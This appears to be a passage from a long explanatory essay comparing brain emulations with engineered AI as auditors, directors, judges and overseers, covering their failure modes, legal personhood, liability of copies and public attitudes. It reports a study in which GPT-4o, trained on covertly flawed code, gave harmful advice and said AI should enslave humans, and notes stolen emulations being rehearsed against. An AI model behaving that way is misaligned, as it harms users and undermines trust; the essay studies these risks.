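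| Bribery | Bans on gifts, disclosure of assets, prosecution | A short-lived copy has no assets to disclose, so investigators must look for others who benefit |
| Favouritism | Rotation between clients, withdrawal from cases that involve friends | Rotation fails if the replacement is a copy with the same friends |
| Overconfidence | Written reasons, review by a second auditor | Review is weak if the second auditor is a copy |

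No comparable body of experience exists for engineered AI. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of people in behavioural research, notes that researchers have spent years learning why people give inaccurate answers and how to detect them. Language models require new intuitions and new measurements. An audit firm using engineered AI would face the same problem. It knows how to check whether a human auditor has grown too fond of a client, but it has less practice checking whether an AI auditor reads a contract differently when its clauses are reordered.

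Safeguards also depend on people using them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, concludes that a human check is most valuable when a system is almost good enough. But an employee who delegates saves effort, while the employer bears part of the loss from any error, so employees may delegate more than the employer would want. A junior auditor might rely too much on an emulated colleague for the same reason, especially one with an excellent reputation.

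### Failings that no human official has had

A faulty emulation might behave normally at first and change later. A serious mistake in the rules for how neurons respond from moment to moment would probably show at once, because the emulation would be incoherent. But a mistake in the learning rules, which govern how connections change with experience, might show only after the emulation had been working for months.

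Human character is sensitive to the chemistry behind learning. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair the forming of new memories, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. By contrast, some patients who have lost a good deal of brain tissue can still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble someone on long-term medication, recognisably the same person but more anxious, less careful or slower to learn from a mistake. Larger errors might push the simulated brain into states that no living brain can enter, and people's experience of one another would then not help them predict its behaviour.

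Researchers can't easily check the learning rules either. Because a detailed scan destroys the brain, nobody can watch the same connections change over several weeks. Daily resets would stop the damage from building up, but they don't suit a long audit.

The change could also be deliberate. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, worried that emulations might gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity, according to the workshop summary *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019). An emulated auditor changed in this way could still look and sound like the original, so observers would keep expecting the original's mistakes.

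An experiment with language models gives some idea of how often copies that share a flaw might fail together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports on 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must work out what their partners are thinking. Three copies of one model judged the same teammate. Some teammates were hard to read, and this alone made all three copies fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Errors peculiar to the model raised joint failures by a further 66% for Claude Opus 5.5, but two smaller models showed no such excess.

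Using different models removed the errors specific to one model, but the hard cases were still hard for all of them. A bank could likewise pair the emulated auditor with an emulation of someone else, or with an engineered system. The two would be less likely to share a blind spot, but both might still miss a well-hidden fraud.

An emulation's speed could also make its mistakes harder to foresee. With present kinds of hardware, a human-scale emulation might reach about five times human speed. An auditor who met the board every three months would then live fifteen months between meetings. If she had been scanned at 55 and ran continuously for ten years, she would have 105 years of memories, fifty of them from inside the bank's computers. Nobody knows how such a life would affect a person's judgement, and people who knew her before the scan would know less and less about her.

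An emulation is also a file that thieves can copy. Gizmodo reports a concern from Anders Sandberg, who has written widely on brain emulation, that digital minds could be subject to illegal copying, editing and instant erasure. A criminal who stole a copy of an emulated auditor could expose her memories. He could also run the copy in private, try thousands of forged invoices and sad stories on it, find which ones worked, and use those on the original at the bank. Predictability would then help the attacker more than the bank. Criminals can bribe or deceive a living auditor, but they can't rehearse on her and wipe her memory after each failure.

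Tampering is harder to notice than theft, because an altered auditor would keep her name, her voice and most of her habits. The bank could detect any change to the stored file by comparing its digital fingerprint with the original's. This check would not help with a copy that had been working for three months, because ordinary experience changes the file too.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that the risks of brain emulation depend strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing power, but more likely to destabilise international politics if that power is easy to steal. They lean tentatively towards publishing the code, which they think would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure but might make it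 more dangerous if they can't. Theft and tampering threaten engineered auditors in much the same way, but users have less reason to assume that an engineered auditor is protected by being a single body in a single place, because it never had that protection.

### The case for engineered AI

Sceptics about emulation would rather design a mind's limits than inherit them from a brain. An engineered auditor, for example, could have no desire for money, keep no memories between clients, and refer every doubtful case to a human. Sceptics also doubt that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in the very strange circumstances of an emulation's life.

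Developers can also look inside an engineered AI. They can record all the activity in a language model while it produces an answer, alter one part and run it again. The owner of an emulation could do the same, since it too is software, but recording the activity of 86 billion simulated neurons would not be enough to understand what it means. Researchers have years of practice studying the internals of language models and none with human emulations.

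Some of these limits would work equally well for either candidate. The bank could run an emulation without network access and let her send only a standard form. The sceptics' argument is stronger for limits inside the mind, such as having no interest in money, because developers can choose what an engineered system learns to pursue. But developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training can have effects that nobody intended.

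In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the code's recipient was not told about. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, giving harmful advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were of this kind. A bank that taught its engineered auditor to overlook one sort of missing paperwork could not assume that the rest of its behavior would stay the same.

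In repeated tests, AI models have been less consistent than one might expect of software. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the models' tools fail. Accuracy improved much faster than reliability. Models that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, even with random sampling switched off where possible, and many still had trouble when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of doing a task.

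Recent models did better in two ways that matter to a bank. They broke rules less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the customer-service tasks. Their stated confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, so answers given with 80% confidence were right closer to 80% of the time. To send doubtful accounts to a specialist, a bank also needs the model to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Newer models improved at this in the customer-service tasks but not in the general tasks, where some of the latest were worse.

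Rabanser and colleagues tested no people, so their results cannot show that a human auditor, living or emulated, would be more consistent. People also contradict themselves and are swayed by wording. An emulation might not repeat itself exactly either. Part of the variation in language models comes from rounding differences when many processors share the work, and an emulation spread over thousands of processors would probably have the same problem.

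### Do language models already have human characters?

An emulation's familiarity is less of an advantage if engineered AI inherits a human character from human writing. Language models certainly have a human manner. According to *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), their displays of empathy or self-awareness may come from the training data or from deliberate design. Neither origin guarantees that a model also has the rest of a human character.

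*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of language models in psychology, notes that the models have reproduced human behaviour in ultimatum games, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, and in versions of Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Even Betley's result looks less strange if training changed the character the model was playing. In that case, ordinary judgement of character would have been a fair guide to what the model did next, because most people would expect someone who secretly sabotages software to be dishonest elsewhere too.

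Language models' resemblance to people breaks down in ways that an observer would struggle to predict. *From Prompts to Constructs* reports that the models did not reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many people's independent guesses to average close to the truth. The review suggests that models do better where behaviour follows shared social scripts than where it depends on differences between individuals. In the economic games, GPT-4o gave a stranger almost half its tokens, far more than people did, but betrayed its partner in the prisoner's dilemma about 90% of the time. Someone who had seen only its generosity would probably have expected it to cooperate.

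*This human study did not involve human subjects* points out that a model may respond like a person to a well-known scenario because the scenario was in its training data, but respond quite differently to a new one that looks similar to us. Textbook frauds are common in training data, so an engineered auditor might handle every one of them as an experienced human would. The bank would learn little from this about how the auditor would treat a fraud that nobody had yet described.

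Whatever the bank learned about its engineered auditor might also go out of date quickly. Findings about one model do not automatically carry over to another, as *From Prompts to Constructs* points out, because models differ in their design and training, and new versions now appear every few months. The bank could keep an old version whose failings it knew, but it would miss out on improvements. An emulation could move to faster and cheaper computers without becoming a different person, if the simulation itself stayed the same, so her colleagues would not have to get to know her again.

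## Would the law treat an emulation as a person?

The emulated auditor could not sign a contract, own a house or be sued in her own name unless the law recognised her as a person. Legal systems recognise natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are other bodies that can hold rights and duties, mostly companies. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes two grounds for this recognition. The inherent ground is moral standing, which means that some beings matter for their own sake and deserve protection whether or not it is useful to anyone else. The instrumental ground is convenience. A company can own a factory and pay damages because that is simpler than dealing with thousands of shareholders one by one.

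An emulation would have about as good a claim to legal personhood as a company has on grounds of convenience, since the auditor's clients would like to be able to sue her. She could also claim moral standing, which a company cannot, because it has no experiences apart from those of the people in it. A faithful emulation would remember a childhood and make plans, and would probably object to deletion. Chesterman notes that natural persons get their status from being human, which leaves open whether a human mind without a human body would qualify. The category of persons has grown before. Roman law treated slaves as property, and English common law treated a married couple as one person, the husband. Chesterman regards these changes as political achievements rather than discoveries, so moral standing would support an emulation's case for recognition but not guarantee it.

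Chesterman rejects the comparison between engineered AI and companies because a company's decisions trace back to human beings, whereas an AI's actions may be opaque even to its makers. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell injured people to sue the car, which owns nothing. He concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. The same worry applies to an emulated auditor without savings, because a dishonest bank could blame her for its own fraud. Her owner could instead set up an ordinary company to hold her contracts and insurance, an arrangement Chesterman accepts for AI if one is needed. Clients could then sue the company, but the auditor would still have no right to refuse deletion.

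### A judge dies in the scanner

Suppose an American federal judge has her brain scanned, the scan destroys it, and a week later a copy starts running with her memories and her way of reasoning. No court has ruled on such a case, so we can only infer how the law would treat the copy from rules that lawmakers wrote for ordinary deaths.

The judge would almost certainly be legally dead. Under the model definition that most American states follow, a person is dead once their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or once their entire brain has irreversibly stopped functioning. The judge meets the first test because her heart has stopped for good, although the copy's lawyer might argue that her brain's functions had moved to a computer and had not stopped. If she was alive when the technicians began, they could also face homicide charges, because consent is generally no defence.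 A cautious company would wait until its customers had died of other causes, which would make their deaths even harder to dispute.

Her marriage would then end and her property would pass to her heirs. She could not leave her house to the copy, because only a legal person can own one. She could leave money to a human trustee to pay for the copy's computing, much as some people provide for a pet, but the trustee would control the money. If a court later decided that the copy was the same person as the judge, her heirs might already have sold the house. A ruling of death can be hard to reverse even for someone whose body is alive. In 2013 an Ohio court refused to reverse a ruling that Donald Miller Jr. was dead, although Miller was in the courtroom, because the state's three-year limit for changing such rulings had passed.

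If a judge died and was emulated, her seat on the court would fall vacant. In *Yovino v. Rizo* (2019), the US Supreme Court reviewed an appeals court decision that counted the vote of Stephen Reinhardt, a judge who had died eleven days before the decision was issued. Reinhardt had written the opinion and his colleagues knew how he had voted, but the Supreme Court threw the decision out, remarking that federal judges are appointed "for life, not for eternity". By that reasoning, even a copy whose rulings would match the dead judge's exactly could not take over her seat. The copy would need a new appointment, if the rules on who may hold the office allowed one.

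A second copy would make it much harder to claim that an emulation is the same person as the judge. If the laboratory started two, both would remember being her, but there would be only one seat, one house and one husband. A court could prefer the copy that started first or the one named in her will, but neither fact would make that copy more like her. The court could avoid choosing by treating both as new people, with rights of their own and no claim to hers. Moral standing supports that solution, since it is a reason to protect each copy whether or not she is the judge.

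In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation dies, while about 27% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively side with the minority and compare emulation to waking from a coma. If the majority is right, the emulated auditor is a new person who remembers another woman's career. Her character might predict her conduct just as well, but she would have no obvious claim to the other woman's licence.

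### Would laws against AI personhood apply to her?

Some American states have already ruled out personhood for AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri had bills pending in June. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel announced another (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). No court has applied any of these measures to an emulation, so their effect on one depends on how courts interpret their wording.

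Idaho's law leaves the most room for argument. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* summarises it as a ban on granting personhood to artificial intelligence. The one-sentence statute also covers nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and it doesn't define artificial intelligence. The auditor's lawyer could argue that an artificial mind is one somebody designed, whereas hers came from an ordinary human life. The state could reply that any mind running on a computer is artificial, and that the computer is also an inanimate object. Utah's longer list includes land, weather and plants, which suggests that legislators were thinking about rivers and forests as much as software. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that the Utah and Idaho measures stop any government entity from recognising AI as a legal person. A licensing board that took the state's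 view of the auditor would have to refuse to license her.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would be much harder to avoid. It defines AI broadly, as any software or machine "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" such as learning. The rest of the definition, which the LessWrong post *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes in full, requires the system to produce outputs by algorithms, rules or "other computational methods". An emulation is software that learns, solves problems and computes its outputs. Her lawyer's best argument would be that she isn't "simulating" anything, since brain researchers would say that she is not a simulation. But a court would more probably use the word's everyday meaning, which easily covers a computer model of a brain.

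Ohio's H.B. 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). If the bill covered emulations, Ohio would declare the emulated auditor incapable of feeling without examining her, and she could not run an audit firm.

Tennessee's SB 837 goes further in one respect, by excluding AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). It passed the two chambers by 26 votes to 6 and 93 to 2. An emulation's strongest argument for personhood is that she is still the natural person whose brain was scanned, but that argument would fail if a court counted her as AI. It is unclear whether the bill is in force. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April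 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it that month, but the same site's weekly summary listed it as awaiting his signature on 26 April, and The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June.

Some of the sponsors' reasons apply to emulations better than others. Cody Maynard, who introduced Oklahoma's bill, told reporters that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer, but that poorly describes a mind that began in a human body. News From The States reports that Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor in Ohio, wants courts to blame the human who did wrong, not a machine that somebody hid behind. A bank could try to hide behind an emulated auditor, but the auditor could also commit fraud herself, and a rule that AI cannot bear liability would then protect her. Claggett also argues that humans, unlike machines, are made in the image of God. Religious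 voters could disagree about whether that includes a copy, although the finding that believers in an afterlife approve less of uploading suggests that many would say no.

A legislature can amend an ordinary statute at any time, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in objecting that such laws close the question permanently. An exception for emulations would take one sentence, but until the legislature added it, an emulation would have to persuade a court that a law about software did not apply to her.

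### Votes for copies

If the law recognised emulations as persons, they would raise a problem that no other new group of voters has, because they could copy themselves. In an election where one candidate leads by 110,000 votes to 90,000, a single emulation on the losing side could reverse the result without persuading anyone, by making 20,001 copies of herself, if every copy had a vote.

Dearnaley proposes in *3. Uploading* that an upload inherit the vote and human rights of the biological person it came from, and share them with all later copies. If the scan leaves the original alive, the original would share them too. He leaves open how they would divide the vote and rights among themselves. Dearnaley thinks a society that denied uploads these rights would have to forbid uploading, at least in effect, because few people would choose to become second-class citizens except to escape death,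 and those who planned to upload would campaign for upload rights while still alive.

The 20,001 copies could easily divide a vote, either by each casting a fraction of it or by holding a ballot among themselves, but other rights, such as the right to a fair trial, can't be divided. Dearnaley's rule also gives all the copies together only one person's moral worth. Taken literally, that would make it a very small wrong to delete one of a hundred copies of an auditor, even if she had lived apart from the others for ten years and badly wanted to go on living.

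Bostrom and Shulman avoid this result by separating moral status from political power. They propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They also hold that running a mind twice produces twice as much experience, so a hundred suffering copies are a hundred times as bad as one. But they don't think equal status has to mean equal votes, and suggest that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them. They argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

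The choice between those two policies matters a great deal to a bank with a hundred branches. The bank would lose nothing if copies had to share a vote, because it needs them only as auditors. Strict limits on copying, however, could remove one of the main reasons to prefer an emulation to a living employee. Giving each copy full protection from harm while rationing votes therefore seems both fairer to the copies and more useful to employers, although it would create a large class of people with little say in the laws they live under.

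Legal personhood might not give an emulation the vote. A reader of Dearnaley's essay points out that states restrict voting by age, citizenship and other criteria. An emulation could have the legal position of a foreign resident, who can own property and sue but not vote. The reader also doubts Dearnaley's argument that a technologically advanced society has to treat everyone as equals because a disaffected minority could do so much damage. Uploads who made trouble, the reader argues, could be powered down or copied less often.

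### Which copy answers for a crime?

One reason to trust a humanlike mind is that it has something to lose. The threat of prison or disgrace deters most people and should deter a faithful copy of a person, but the threat is weaker if nobody can tell whom to punish.

Suppose the auditor splits into two copies on Monday, and one of them takes a bribe on Tuesday. Criminal law generally punishes people for what they themselves did or helped to do, so the other copy is innocent, even if she would have taken the same bribe. If the guilty copy ended on Tuesday evening, as planned, only copies that never took a bribe are left to punish. Now suppose the auditor takes the bribe on Tuesday and splits on Wednesday. Both copies remember taking it, and each is as plausibly the culprit as the other. Punishing both would double the sentence, but punishing neither would let anyone escape conviction by making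 a copy.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share responsibility, just as courts hold people responsible for what they did when they were younger. They note that two copies may be more alike than one person is at widely separated ages. The analogy fits the Wednesday split well, since both copies are later stages of the woman who took the bribe, but it fits the Monday split poorly, because the innocent copy is not a later stage of the guilty one. Compensation would be easier to share than guilt, since business partners are already liable for many of one another's debts, and a law could make copies repay a victim together without convicting any of them of another's crime.

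Deterrence also weakens if copies care about each other as much as about themselves. A five-year prison sentence for one of a hundred auditors would take away only 1% of the group's time over those years, which the group might accept in exchange for a large bribe. For groups whose members will sacrifice themselves to a common goal, Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming the penalty at the goal or at whoever created the minds. A regulator could, for example, withdraw every copy's licence when one committed fraud. That would deter fraud much more strongly, but it would also punish 99 auditors who had done nothing wrong and give each of them a reason to conceal the fraud if she found it first.

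Courts would also have to decide how to measure a prison sentence. A copy running at five times human speed would experience a five-year term as twenty-five years, and one that the prison paused for the whole term would experience no time.

A law like Ohio's would avoid all these questions by barring AI from bearing liability. If it covered emulations, the bank or a human would have to pay for the auditor's frauds, just as they would for an engineered system's. The auditor could still fear deletion or disgrace, but she would not have to fear a court, so the bank would lose one of its reasons for preferring her.

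### Public attitudes

Whether legislators made an exception for emulations would depend partly on how voters saw them. The best evidence comes from a series of American surveys by the Sentience Institute. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports on the first wave, a survey of 1,232 adults in late 2021, with answers weighted to match the US population. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how much moral concern they thought they should show for eleven kinds of robot or AI, including companion robots, cleaning robots, personal assistants and language algorithms. Exact digital copies of human brains averaged 3.33, while video game characters averaged 2.46.

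Brain copies scored 3.43 in 2023, the highest of the eleven (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues 2024). It is doubtful how much attitudes had changed. That paper treats the rise in moral concern since 2021 as statistically significant, but the institute's own report on the 2023 wave, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2023), finds significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons. It names concern for animal-like companion robots among them, but not concern for brain copies. A rise of a tenth of a point would matter little even if it were significant.

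The survey results are only modestly encouraging for emulations. Brain copies scored a little above the middle of the scale, on a question that invites people to sound caring. The kind of AI explained only about 5% of the variation in answers. Participants also chose between pairs of circles to show how connected each kind was to humans. In 2023 they did not place brain copies statistically significantly closer to humans than language algorithms or video game characters. People apparently felt they owed brain copies more concern but did not see them as any closer to being part of their own group.

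Support for rights was weaker than concern. In 2021, 37% of those with an opinion favoured legal rights for sentient AIs, and 80% agreed that robots and AIs should be subservient to humans. The questionnaire defined "robots/AIs" to include virtual copies of human brains, much as Ohio's definition would, but many participants were probably picturing robots. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) asked another 1,099 adults specifically about mind uploading and found general opposition.

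Survey results also depend heavily on how researchers recruit participants. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the 2024 questionnaire to 1,099 people from a nationally representative sample and 1,510 from Prolific. Average concern across the eleven kinds was 2.94 in the national sample and 2.51 on Prolific, and differences in age, income, politics and experience of AI explained very little of the gap. The Machiavellianism study of attitudes to uploading recruited its participants from Prolific, so its average approval may not hold for the general public.

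Experts are more confident that an emulation could have a mind worth protecting than that a machine-learning system could. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in early 2025, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and forecasters. The respondents' median estimate was 88% that brain simulations could in principle have subjective experience, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. But they gave a median probability of only 15% that the first conscious computer system would be a brain simulation, against 50% for a machine-learning system. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

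The experts also forecast public opinion ten years after the first digital mind is created. Their median estimates were that 50% of citizens would support basic protection from harm and 30% would support civil rights such as self-ownership. Both estimates assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, so support for emulations could differ. Emulations might attract more sympathy as former humans, or less if people saw them as impostors.

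Some of the experts observed that protection from harm has often come before civil rights. If the law treated emulations in the same order, the bank could lose the power to test and delete its emulated auditor years before she gained the right to sign the accounts.

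## Which offices are reserved for humans, and would an emulation be accepted in them?

Lawmakers have reserved many offices for humans, however able other candidates may be. Such a rule would help an emulation only if it excluded engineered AI but admitted emulations. Most of these rules were written before either was a serious prospect, so their wording rarely settles whether an emulation qualifies, and much depends on why people want a human in the office.

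Some people want a human in an office because they think only a human can do the job well. Others want accountability, so that someone stands to lose money, a career or their freedom if a decision is bad. Still others believe that a human ought to make certain decisions even if a machine would make them better. Many people, for example, think it wrong for a computer to send someone to prison. Economists who study what paid work would survive very capable machines call this kind of belief a moral limit on automation. They distinguish it from a preference limit, which is only a taste for human work. For example, people still watch human chess players although computers beat them all, but nobody thinks it wrong for computers to play.

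If engineered AI does most mental work better, competence will stop being a reason to exclude it from these offices. Accountability is a reason to prefer an emulation only if courts can punish her but not the engineered system, which depends on whether she is a legal person. The moral belief that humans should fill these offices could favour her for much longer, if those who hold it regard a human mind on a computer as human.

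### Company directors

Directors set a company's direction, appoint its managers and must put its interests before their own. Under section 141(b) of the Delaware Code, each director "shall be a natural person". This rule applies to many large companies, since 68% of the Fortune 500 were Delaware companies in 2022, according to Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026). Section 155 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* only requires at least one director to be a natural person, which the official notes explain as "an individual". The others may be companies or other legal persons.

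The British rule began as a change to company law unrelated to machines. Before 2006, a company could appoint another company as its director without restriction (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017). In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule that every director must be a natural person, largely to stop people hiding behind chains of companies, but the government had still not brought it into force a decade later. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) criticizes such limits because they prevent a company from hiring a specialist firm to serve as its board. The dispute is about accountability and good management, and neither concern rules out a mind without a body, as long as somebody can sue it.

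A Delaware court could let the emulated auditor join a board if it regarded her as the woman whose brain was scanned, but not if it regarded her as AI. Bills before the Ohio Legislature and the Missouri House of Representatives would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators in 12 states have introduced similar bills since 2022 and that four states, including Tennessee, have enacted one. Because Tennessee's measure changes the legal meaning of "natural person", a single ruling there that emulations are AI could exclude them from every post that state law reserves for natural persons.

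In Britain, an emulation might take part in a company's board indirectly. An ordinary company that held her contracts and insurance could serve as a director alongside a living one, and she could make that company's decisions, as could an engineered AI.

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an engineered AI system called SKAI had become an independent director with a vote on its board (*First in the Region*, 2025). SKAI draws on the board's decisions since 2008, among other documents. The fund's chief executive says it voted on every item at its first meeting. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, and that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

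Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakh company law restricts board membership to natural persons and also forbids directors to delegate their work. Human operators upload SKAI's papers and set up its part in meetings, and someone would have to sign its ballot whenever the board votes by post. A court might treat this as delegation. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court overturns a decision in which SKAI took part.

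An emulated director could read the papers, argue with her colleagues and sign her own ballot, so the complaint about delegation would no longer apply. But there would still be doubt about whether she was a natural person, so investors would want the same written promises, and the bank would pay for that uncertainty however good her judgement was. A living director would not raise that doubt and would probably cost much less.

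People in the business also object on grounds of accountability. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that a bot can't be personally responsible in law and that nobody can vouch that it is fit to sit on a board. The emulated auditor does better on fitness, because former colleagues could vouch for the woman she was copied from. Some lawyers already think engineered AI could do the work competently. *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) praises an article by the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li suggesting that an AI agent could effectively take a humanlike decision-making role in running companies.

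A draft Delaware law would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company" (AIC), in which an owner would provide the capital and an AI agent would manage the business, with no board, executives or employees. The draft awaits the legislature's return in January 2027. The company could own property, sign contracts and go to court. Spotlight Delaware (2026) quotes the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz: "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company." Supporters writing in Fortune (2026) argue that a legal entity gives injured people a clear target for their claims. Fasken notes that critics see no need for the new entity, since AI can already work inside companies that humans run.

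The draft is cautious in its details. It sets up a 30-month trial and limits most tests to 24 months. A committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice would decide which applicants to admit. Each AI would have to check its planned actions against built-in limits before carrying them out.

An emulation might qualify to manage such a company. The bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The system must also perceive its surroundings, model them and use the models to work out options. An emulation would easily meet most of this definition, though her lawyer could argue that she has objectives of her own. But she would manage the company as an AI, competing with engineered systems admitted on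 the same terms. Applicants must also swear that they can terminate their AI agent at the end of the trial, or sooner if the committee suspends them, and terminating an emulation might mean killing her.

### Overseeing other AI

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Judging whether people are creditworthy is one high-risk use, so a bank that scores loan applicants with engineered AI will need a human overseer.

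The duty has not yet taken effect. The EU has postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Nothing in that explanation suggests that legislators had come to doubt the need for human oversight.

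Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much, since an overseer who approves everything adds little. None of this requires a living body. An emulation running at five times human speed could examine five times as many loan decisions in a day as the living auditor, and thirty years of checking other people's figures would be useful training.

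Her difficulty is again the phrase "natural persons", and if she lost the argument, she could also be classed as an AI system herself. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with some autonomy, which infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as decisions. She could object that nobody designed her mind, but engineers would certainly have designed the program that runs it. If a court found that she was an AI system, and the bank used her to help decide who got a loan, she would need a human overseer of her own, so the bank might as well give the original job to that human.

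Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two natural persons have separately verified it, although the EU or a member state can waive this for police and border work if it considers the requirement disproportionate. If emulations counted as natural persons, two copies of one auditor could technically comply but would hardly serve the rule's purpose, so a regulator would need to require copies of different people.

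### Judges and arbitrators

The US Constitution sets no age, citizenship or legal training requirements for federal judges. It also doesn't require them to be human, presumably because nobody thought it necessary to say so. A president could nominate an emulation and the Senate could confirm her, but the first person to lose a case before her would ask a higher court to decide whether she was legally a judge. German law, by contrast, requires judges to have German citizenship, legal qualifications and "social competence", and an emulation might find citizenship harder to prove than social competence.

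Newer rules target engineered AI. In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told courts that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place. The preamble to the EU AI Act also states that the final decision in a court must remain a human activity. An emulation could argue that her decisions are a human activity, but her opponent would answer that the legislators were plainly thinking of biological humans.

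Competence is harder to define for judges than for auditors because people disagree about what good judging is. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an imaginary war-crimes appeal that an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges had done the opposite. People who think judges should apply the law as written would prefer GPT-4o, but those who value mercy might prefer an emulation of an experienced judge, who would keep the judge's sympathies, including unfair ones.

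There are several moral arguments for human judges. One is that only a rational being with a conscience can make a moral judgement, and that a machine can merely copy the result. A faithful emulation would probably qualify. Another is that only a human can be answerable for a sentence, in which case an emulation would qualify if the law could hold her to account. A third is based on solidarity between judge and defendant, who share the same kind of life. An emulation remembers being young and afraid, and she knows what ten years meant in her old life. But she can no longer fall ill or grow old, and she might spend a ten-year sentence inactive in storage. A defendant could reasonably doubt that the two of them still had enough in common.

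These objections may also be less firm than they sound. A person who opposes machine judges partly because machines make mistakes could change their mind if the mistakes became rare enough. Only someone who would refuse a machine judge regardless of its results has an objection that better engineering could not remove.

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties to a dispute agree to obey. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and issues. Having a human in this role satisfies the many laws that assume a human arbitrator. In France, for example, only a natural person with full civil rights may arbitrate a domestic dispute. Under England's Arbitration Act 1996 an arbitrator's authority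 is personal and ends with death, so the emulation of a dead arbitrator would need a new appointment even to finish a case she remembered hearing. The US Federal Arbitration Act does not expressly require a human.

If emulations ever decide disputes, they will probably start in arbitration, because only the parties have to accept the arbitrator. Large companies already choose individual arbitrators for reputations built over decades, and emulated copies of a respected arbitrator could hear far more cases than she could alone. The losing party might still ask a court to set the decision aside, arguing that the emulation was not a lawful arbitrator. Companies that are free to choose an emulation are also usually free to choose a cheaper engineered system.

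### Elected office and ministries

A politician has to be eligible and win enough votes, but doesn't have to be the most competent candidate. The human connection matters more in elected office than in a boardroom, because elected officials are supposed to share the voters' interests and leave when the voters tell them to.

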